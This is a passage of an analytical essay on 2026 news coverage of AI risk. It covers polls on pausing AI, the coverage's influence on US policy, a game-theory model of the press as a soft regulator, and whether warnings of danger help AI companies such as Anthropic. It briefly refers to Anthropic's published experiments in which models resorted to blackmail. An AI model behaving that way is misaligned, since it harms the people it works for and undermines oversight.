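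Support for a pause depends on the alternatives offered, and many people who accept a pause over carrying on would evidently prefer something milder. In Politico's poll, 48 per cent agreed that AI was advanced enough to justify an outright pause, including 58 per cent of 2024 Kamala Harris voters and 44 per cent of Trump voters. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47 per cent preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI rather than stop it.

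Most polls also don't measure how much the demand matters to the people who express it. Before the surge, only 6 per cent of Jain's voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, although 27 per cent thought extinction likely. Agenda-setting concerns an issue's perceived importance, so the 6 per cent figure is the more relevant one. Repeating the question could show whether that figure changed after the September surge.

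Quinnipiac's options on safety standards and evaluation come closer than most to asking about safety research. Annenberg's published questions cover regulation, which level of government should lead and where to put data centres, but not funding for AI safety research or whether people know of any existing safeguards. A respondent can therefore say that the government has done too little without knowing what it has done. When Quinnipiac asked how important it was for the United States to "establish" guardrails, 91 per cent said very or somewhat important, but the word "establish" may lead respondents to think there are none.

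One June poll did mention an existing safeguard. AIPI (2026), a policy group, told respondents that the federal government had been working with major companies so that its experts could test the most advanced models before release, then presented arguments about the arrangement. Because the poll described the testing first, it could not measure how many respondents already knew about it. Pollsters could solve this by asking whether people had heard of the testing before describing it. Knowledge questions like this are practical. Battiston and his colleagues asked how large language models work and offered three answers. Only 24 per cent chose the right one, fewer than the third expected from guessing.

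Without such questions, polls can't show whether a shortage of mitigation news makes people worry more. Many people may doubt that remedies would work. Although a large majority wants the government to regulate AI, only 36 per cent of respondents in the Fox News poll cited by RealClearPolling were confident that the federal government could do so properly, down from 39 per cent in 2023.

### From coverage to decision in Washington

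The first case is Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI. Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI oversight soon after returning to office but, as the Associated Press noted, took more than 16 months to issue a fuller one of his own. His order came less than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, whose danger to computer security was well publicised. The timing could suggest that the Mythos headlines prompted the order.

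But officials did not need newspapers to learn about the danger. According to AIPI's question, government experts were already working with companies to test advanced models by 10 June. The administration also had its own dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had tried to label a security risk. Annenberg's figure of 65 per cent dates from February and March, so public demand for regulation was high before Mythos. The companies were lobbying too, and Altman regularly talks with lawmakers in both parties. Showing that the coverage mattered would require evidence from inside the government, such as drafts or memos. If officials began writing the order before 7 April, the Mythos coverage cannot have prompted it, though the coverage may have affected the order's timing or contents.

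In September, a much larger burst of coverage led first to a refusal from Trump. His posts were clearly a response to the news, so coverage influenced when he spoke, but it did not change his position because, according to Basu, he had long opposed AI regulation, wanted to stay ahead of China, and saw the AI boom as his own achievement. Share prices also fell that Monday at the prospect of a slower build-out, which gave him another reason to play down the danger.

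Within two weeks, however, Trump had discussed the dangers of AI with China's president, Xi Jinping. The coverage may have had some effect here, since Coxon had gone on Fox News to say that Trump could make a "good solid deal with China", and Altman had publicly asked for the government's help with international coordination. But Altman had also met Trump privately the week before the posts, and the two presidents may have planned their conversation before Coxon resigned. China's government has its own reasons to worry about AI and could have raised the subject itself.

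## What coverage rewards AI companies for publishing

AI companies supply much of the news about AI, including many of the warnings. They decide which tests to run, which results to publish and how to announce them. Coverage can bring them customers and investors, or trouble with officials, so it probably influences those decisions. Commentators disagree about the direction of that influence.

### Three accounts of the incentive

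The idea that warnings of danger help sell AI was popular in the autumn of 2026. Serazio (2026), who teaches communication at Boston College, argued in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that companies with such high valuations need to be selling very powerful technology, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a machine that could end civilisation. He accepted that the risks may be real and the warnings sincere, but thought the warnings helped to sell the product, "intentional or not".

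Other critics were harsher. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour wrote that insiders who warn of extinction are really saying that their own work matters more than anything and deserves unprecedented investment. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argued that tales of rogue AI agents win press coverage and impress investors. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for the campaign group Pull The Plug, called this practice "criti-hype", meaning exaggerated self-criticism that promotes a technology. He complained that journalists repeat figures such as a 10 per cent chance of extinction without asking for evidence. Mulgan (2026), in *The AI distraction playbook*, suggested that AI executives are motivated by the need to raise capital, which they can do only if they stress how much the technology will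 transform.

A second account is that news coverage hurts companies that are open. Anthropic made this case in its S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes the company telling investors that regulators had used its disclosures as grounds to scrutinize it more closely than "less transparent competitors". In another passage, Anthropic warned that any safety controversy, "whether actual or perceived", could seriously damage its business, whoever was at fault. A company that believes this has a reason to test less or to keep the results to itself.

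The third account is that visible safety work earns trust. Lansing also thinks talking openly about safety risks is good public relations for Anthropic, because it makes the company look trustworthy to a suspicious public. Mulgan argues more cynically that technology companies support ethics centres and research on model safety nearly always as an alternative to legislation. In his view, the audience for safety work is mainly politicians.

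| Account | What companies should publish more of | What they should publish less of |
|---|---|---|
| Danger sells | Dangers that show how capable a product is, especially before raising money | Ordinary faults that make a product look poor |
| Headlines punish openness | Reassurance and vague statements | Failed tests, especially after a burst of bad press |
| Safety earns trust | Tests, safeguards and repairs, including the company's own failures | Unsupported promises |

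All three accounts could be true of different announcements. A company might gain by revealing that its model is very good at hacking, lose by revealing that it gives bad medical advice, and gain again by fixing that problem. Only some facts can therefore distinguish between the accounts.

### A game between users, developers and the press

*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models the press as a substitute for regulation. One of its examples is Google's AI search feature, which in 2024 advised a user to put glue on pizza. Google adjusted the feature after the advice spread on social media and then in newspapers. In another example, a Vox investigation revealed contract clauses that stopped departing OpenAI employees from criticising the company, and OpenAI removed them.

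One model uses evolutionary game theory, in which strategies that earn more spread through a population. In each round, one user meets one developer, who makes either a safe product, at an extra cost *c*, or an unsafe one. If the user adopts the product, the developer gains a benefit *b* whether or not it is safe. The user gains *B* from a safe product and loses a larger amount, *L*, from an unsafe one.

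Users can adopt everything, refuse everything, or follow one of two news outlets. The careful outlet charges a fee, *f*, and investigates, identifying the developer correctly with probability *q*. The careless outlet is free and guesses at random.

| User's strategy | User's payoff, safe product | User's payoff, unsafe product | Safe developer's payoff | Unsafe developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
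| Adopt everything | *B* | −*L* | *b* − *c* | *b* |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 | −*c* | 0 |
| Follow the careless outlet | *B*/2 | −*L*/2 | *b*/2 − *c* | *b*/2 |
| Follow the careful outlet | *qB* − *f* | −(1 − *q*)*L* − *f* | *qb* − *c* | (1 − *q*)*b* |

Suppose that every user follows the careful outlet. A safe developer then earns *qb* − *c*, and an unsafe one earns (1 − *q*)*b*. Safety pays if the first is larger, which rearranges to:

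(2*q* − 1) × *b* > *c*

If the outlet is right nine times in ten and adoption is worth 0.4, the reward for safety is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and a developer will accept any safety cost below that. If the outlet is right only half the time, the reward is zero.

In the other three rows of the table, a safe developer earns *c* less than an unsafe one, so only users who follow the careful outlet give developers a reason to be safe. If they make up a share *x* of users, the reward for safety shrinks to *x*(2*q* − 1)*b*. With a safety cost of 0.2 and the other values unchanged, at least 62.5 per cent of users would have to follow the outlet for the reward to cover that cost.

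In their simulations, Correia da Fonseca and colleagues found that the press could sustain safe development only if its reporting was accurate and cheap enough. When an outlet was right nine times in ten, safe development collapsed once the user's fee passed about 0.35 or the cost of safety passed about 0.25. The limit on the cost of safety is below 0.32, presumably because some users never follow the careful outlet.

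Even in good conditions, safe development in the model rose and fell. When good journalism has helped make nearly all products safe, users can save the outlet's fee by adopting everything. Unsafe developers then return to exploit them, which makes the careful outlet worth paying for again. With the values in one of the published examples (*B* = 0.4, *L* = 0.8, *f* = 0.05, *q* = 0.9), users do better without the outlet once about 88 per cent of developers are safe.

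The outcome also depended on the starting mix. The cycles continued indefinitely when half of developers were safe at the outset, but when only 45 per cent were, the population collapsed until nobody made safe products and nobody adopted any. Of the 1,172,286 starting mixes the researchers tried, 38.6 per cent ended in collapse. In simulations of small populations whose members sometimes changed strategy at random, those that began in collapse could escape it.

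The model covers only harm to the person who uses the product. It fits a patient who gets bad advice from a health chatbot, but not a bank that an attacker breaks into with an AI hacking tool, because the attacker is the customer and the tool did what he wanted. Customers' choices therefore give developers little reason to prevent many of the gravest dangers, however good the news coverage is.

The model also assumes that the careful outlet will keep investigating. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) presents a companion model in which commentators choose whether to investigate. When users follow a commentator's advice, investigating benefits the commentator only if the cost is less than the chance of being wrong without investigating, multiplied by the sum of the reputation gained from being right and the reputation lost from being wrong. If nobody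 finds out that a safety story was wrong, the commentator loses almost no reputation, so investigating is worthwhile less often. Neither model includes the money that real newsrooms earn from clicks.

### A press that condemns everyone

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues gave each outlet in their model a single accuracy, so the careful outlet is as good at recognising safe developers as at exposing unsafe ones. News-values theory suggests that real newsrooms are better at exposing unsafe developers, because failures are more newsworthy than working safeguards. The researchers proposed adding bias to a later version, as an outlet's initial trust or distrust of all developers.

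A simpler extension, which is not part of their published model, replaces *q* with two probabilities. Let *r* be the chance that the press recognises a safe developer, and *s* the chance that it exposes an unsafe one. If every user follows the press, a safe developer earns *rb* − *c* and an unsafe one earns (1 − *s*)*b*. Safety pays if:

(*r* + *s* − 1) × *b* > *c*

When the two chances are equal, this is the earlier condition. The table uses a benefit of 0.4 and a safety cost of 0.1.

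| What the press does | *s* | *r* | Reward for safety | Does safety pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges both kinds well | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.32 | Yes |
| Exposes well, recognises half | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.16 | Yes |
| Condemns nearly everyone | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | No |
| Praises nearly everyone | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | No |

Developers gain nothing by being safe if the press condemns nine in ten safe developers as well as nine in ten unsafe ones, because users then refuse both kinds equally often. Uncritical coverage has the same effect, and Brennen and Nielsen's study of British news suggests that it was once the more likely problem.

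An extra percentage point of recognition is worth the same as an extra point of exposure. If exposure is at 0.9, it can rise by only 0.1, while recognition may have much more room to rise. In this example, safety becomes worthwhile once *r* passes 0.35. This argument for mitigation stories doesn't depend on how they make readers feel.

This depends on how readers interpret silence. In the model, users get a verdict on every product, but newspapers never mention most products. If users adopt anything they have heard nothing bad about, a safe company loses customers only when the press wrongly condemns it. Then *r* is one minus the chance of a false alarm, and a complete lack of mitigation stories would not hurt the company. If users refuse anything that nobody has vouched for, as a hospital might when buying diagnostic software, the company needs favourable reports. Most people who try a chatbot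 probably behave more like the first group.

Openness can reverse the incentive. In an invented example, users adopt by default, and a careful company that tests its product thoroughly and publishes the failures gets a damning headline half the time (*r* = 0.5). A careless rival that runs few tests gets one 40 per cent of the time (*s* = 0.4). The reward is then −0.1 × *b*, so the careful company would do worse even if safety cost nothing. This matches the punishment account. If frightening headlines attract customers, the model fails for a different reason, because exposure becomes a reward.

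### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from general sale is the critics' favourite example. In the blog post *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the announcement "very much a PR play" and said it had worked, because many reporters were repeating Anthropic's points uncritically. He added that OpenAI, apparently wanting some of the attention, had announced that its own model was just as scary and would not be released to the public either. Naureckas (2026), in *The AI Mythos*, mocked the name, which he said would remind Silicon Valley of horror stories about a monster that will destroy humanity. Anthropic explains the name as Ancient Greek for "utterance" or "narrative".

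The restriction was officially because the model was too dangerous for most people, but it was also partly commercial. According to Anthropic, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) and $125 per million output tokens once the free credits ran out. By October the company had turned selective access into a standing programme with three tiers for security professionals.

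Schneier thought the danger was real, and he expected AI to change computer security before people were ready. The company Aisle had found the same flaws with older, cheaper public models, but he noted that finding a flaw is easier than turning it into an attack.

That distinction was central to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence. The research group combined about 15 tests of hacking ability, most of which measured how well a model exploits flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some sceptics had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one partners received.

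Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. At 21 large organisations, newly recorded serious flaws were 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much funding. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's chief maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools.

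The British government's AI Security Institute also found progress, describing the model in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* as a step up over earlier ones, particularly in simulated attacks with many stages. Wiblin wrote *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* in reply to an accusation that Anthropic had misled the press and his own podcast into exaggerating the model's abilities. He put the chance that people had overstated those abilities at 50%.

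The publicity and OpenAI's imitation fit the idea that danger sells. Epoch AI's review weakens the claim that Anthropic made the danger up, but not Serazio's argument, since a true warning can also be an advertisement. Holding back the model is harder to explain as marketing, because a company that only wanted attention could have made the same claims and sold the model to everyone. Still, scarcity may have made it more desirable.

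Later events fit the punishment account better. In June Anthropic released Fable, a more restricted version of Mythos, to the public. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *The Anthropic ‘Fable’ saga proves* (2026), the company shut off access within days, when the US government classified the model as a dangerous weapon. Schneier wrote in the *Guardian* that Fable was only another small improvement in a long series. If he was right, Anthropic's earlier warnings may have hurt the company more than the model's abilities justified. But government experts could test advanced models themselves, and the administration was already in dispute with the company, so the headlines may have made little difference.

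### Which companies the press covers

Anthropic's coverage in 2025 suggests that neither frightening claims nor safety work reliably brings AI companies attention. Anthropic published the blackmail experiments that year and presented itself as the careful company. Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026), which draws on the media-analysis firm's study of 2025 news, reports that OpenAI received 22 per cent of the coverage of AI companies and Anthropic 4 per cent. ChatGPT featured in 36 per cent of all the articles and Claude in 4 per cent. Nor did Anthropic's emphasis on safety bring it much more favourable coverage than its rivals.

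These figures are evidence against the trust explanation and against any simple claim that danger attracts coverage. They are not decisive, because the press covers what its readers use, and far more of them used ChatGPT. Anthropic might have had even less coverage without its warnings.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's share rose to 17 per cent, while OpenAI's was almost unchanged at 21 per cent. Anthropic moved from eighth place to second, just ahead of Google, and Amodei went from 4 to 17 per cent of the coverage of AI leaders. Sanchis attributes the change to Anthropic's public clashes with the US government over export controls and the military use of AI. She thinks people had heard Anthropic's message for years but believed it only once the company acted on it despite some harm to itself. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* dates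 one of the most serious clashes, the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk, to late February.

This is the best evidence in the coverage data for the trust account, but it has two weaknesses. Mythos Preview also appeared in those six months, and a half-year total cannot separate coverage of it from coverage of the dispute with the government. The count also measures attention, which a company can get by behaving badly. Elon Musk's xAI rose from 4 to 6 per cent over the same period, with a noticeably higher proportion of negative coverage because of controversies over its chatbot, Grok.

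Sanchis's breakdown by subject gives a clearer idea of what a company gains by publishing each kind of safety work. The table gives each topic's share of coverage about how to govern AI.

| Topic | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 27% | 32% |
| Regulation | 29% | 22% |
| Accountability and liability | 8% | 18% |
| Audits and testing | 6% | 17% |
| Transparency | 24% | 5% |
| Standards | 3% | 4% |
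| Safety research | 3% | 3% |

Safety research stayed at 3 per cent, although companies and academics published a great deal of it. Companies get much more coverage for tests. Sanchis separately examined coverage of whether companies' claims to govern AI well were credible. Safety commitments made up 47 per cent of this coverage, testing 39 per cent, red-teaming and audits 9 per cent, and transparency reports 5 per cent. Commitments therefore received about nine times as much of this coverage as transparency reports, which would let outsiders check them.

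However, much of the coverage of commitments asked whether companies were keeping them. A promise gives reporters a standard for judging the company, and a broken promise is easy to report as a threat. Companies that expect this might make fewer or vaguer promises. AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* reports that Anthropic weakened one of its promises in 2026. Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, said that the company was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. The headline links the change to competition, which suggests that Anthropic valued keeping pace with its rivals more than any trust the principle had earned.

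### Longer documents and a 69,800-word warning

Anthropic, at least, has not published less after critical coverage, contrary to what the punishment account implies. Within a month of the blackmail headlines of May 2025, it published a larger study of the same behaviour. Its system card for Claude Opus 4 had 120 pages, and the one for Mythos Preview had 244. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the Mythos Preview card was the first that Anthropic had published for a model it was not selling. OpenAI also published more detail about its safeguards after its September pause.

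Anthropic is a poor test of whether bad headlines discourage safety testing, because safety is part of its brand and it is the company least likely to cut back. If another company stopped testing for deception because of bad headlines, there would be no document or date recording the change, so the record is bound to understate this effect. Researchers could partly correct for this by comparing each developer's successive system cards and listing the tests that disappear.

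The S-1 that Anthropic filed in October 2026 is a better test, because it was addressed to investors, whom frightening claims supposedly impress. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reported that its section on risks had 69,800 words, compared with 50,400 for the quantum-computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that the company told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

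Companies list every conceivable risk in a prospectus so that shareholders cannot later sue them for concealing one, so the length of the list doesn't show that publicising danger is good for business. The State of AI, a newsletter, argued that for five years Anthropic had been able to talk about existential risk with unusually little downside, and that doing so had helped to set the company apart. In a prospectus, management is legally liable for the same statements, so the incentive to be candid comes from the law rather than from press coverage. Lansing suggested that this liability affected the company's public remarks as well, since Amodei could hardly deny Coxon's warnings in September when a draft on file confirmed them.

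Anthropic's IPO filing discussed risks to investors at length but said much less about catastrophic danger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, found that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated the problem of making AI behave as a fairly ordinary one. He concluded that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" and trying to sound like a normal company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the company had said little about risks to everyone else. If extinction were a good sales pitch to shareholders, the filing would have been the best place to use it. Its brief treatment there counts against the claim that danger sells, at least to people who are about to buy shares.

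Lansing's account of Anthropic's lobbying is relevant to Mulgan's suspicion that safety work is a substitute for law. The company opposed California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and later endorsed SB 53, which Lansing considers far weaker. In 2026 it also promoted its own federal bill, which would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people. Anthropic evidently wants some regulation, though it may want to write the rules itself. It told investors that the measures it supports could slow its own growth.

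### Warnings from employees

Statements by former employees are useful evidence because they no longer speak for the company. When Coxon resigned, he wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt" (quoted in Serazio), anticipating that accusation. He had little to gain from Anthropic's sales, and he attacked both Anthropic and its main rival.

By his own account, reported in The State of AI, he joined Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. This supports the idea that a visible commitment to safety earns trust and can attract staff as well as customers. But he also told the *Wall Street Journal* that the safety work, though sincere, is hard to protect when competitors are moving ahead. Samuel Marks, who was still at Anthropic, also pointed to competition in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Speaking for himself, he said the people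 building AI think it "could cause human extinction", and he partly blamed competition for customers and money for companies pressing on regardless.

According to the headline of the City AM article, Anthropic replied to Coxon that it had the strongest safeguards. The company was then preparing its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. If Anthropic's managers had thought fear would attract buyers, they would have had no need to reassure them, so the reply suggests that they expected safety to be more persuasive than danger. Serazio could answer that Coxon had already raised the fear, so Anthropic didn't have to.

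The warnings did not stop Anthropic from going public. WNYC's *How Anthropic Sells Itself as an 'Ethical' AI Company* reports that its IPO in November was the largest in history, though the share price soon fell. Seymour had already pointed out that doomsday talk had not hurt business. But investors also had ordinary reasons to buy. Mowshowitz found a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of the year in the filing, and Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic is isolated in every AI fight, and winning anyway*, noted that Anthropic was already the world's most valuable startup in July, before the September panic. The IPO shows that investors could tolerate warnings of extinction, but not that the warnings attracted them.

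Investors, however, may discourage caution. Straight Arrow News suggested that if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot, analysts might judge Anthropic slow and "too safe", even if its caution was justified.

Spreading alarm about AI can harm the people who do it. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* reports that in April a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, according to a criminal complaint, and then threatened staff at the company's headquarters. Altman later asked the public to lower the temperature of the debate about AI, and the column asks who had raised it. One attack is weak evidence of the usual effects of frightening news, but it gives executives a personal reason to speak more calmly, which the idea that danger sells leaves out.

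Now that the public can trade Anthropic's shares, researchers could test the accounts more directly. They could sort the company's announcements into dangerous capabilities, ordinary faults and working safeguards, and compare the share price after each with the movement of technology shares in general. The price should rise after announcements of dangerous capabilities if publicity about danger attracts investors, and after announcements of safeguards if safety earns trust. If the press punishes openness, the price should fall after the company discloses faults, and fall further when coverage is heavier. Customers and employees may react differently from shareholders, so researchers could also compare sign-ups and job applications after each announcement, if the company released the figures.
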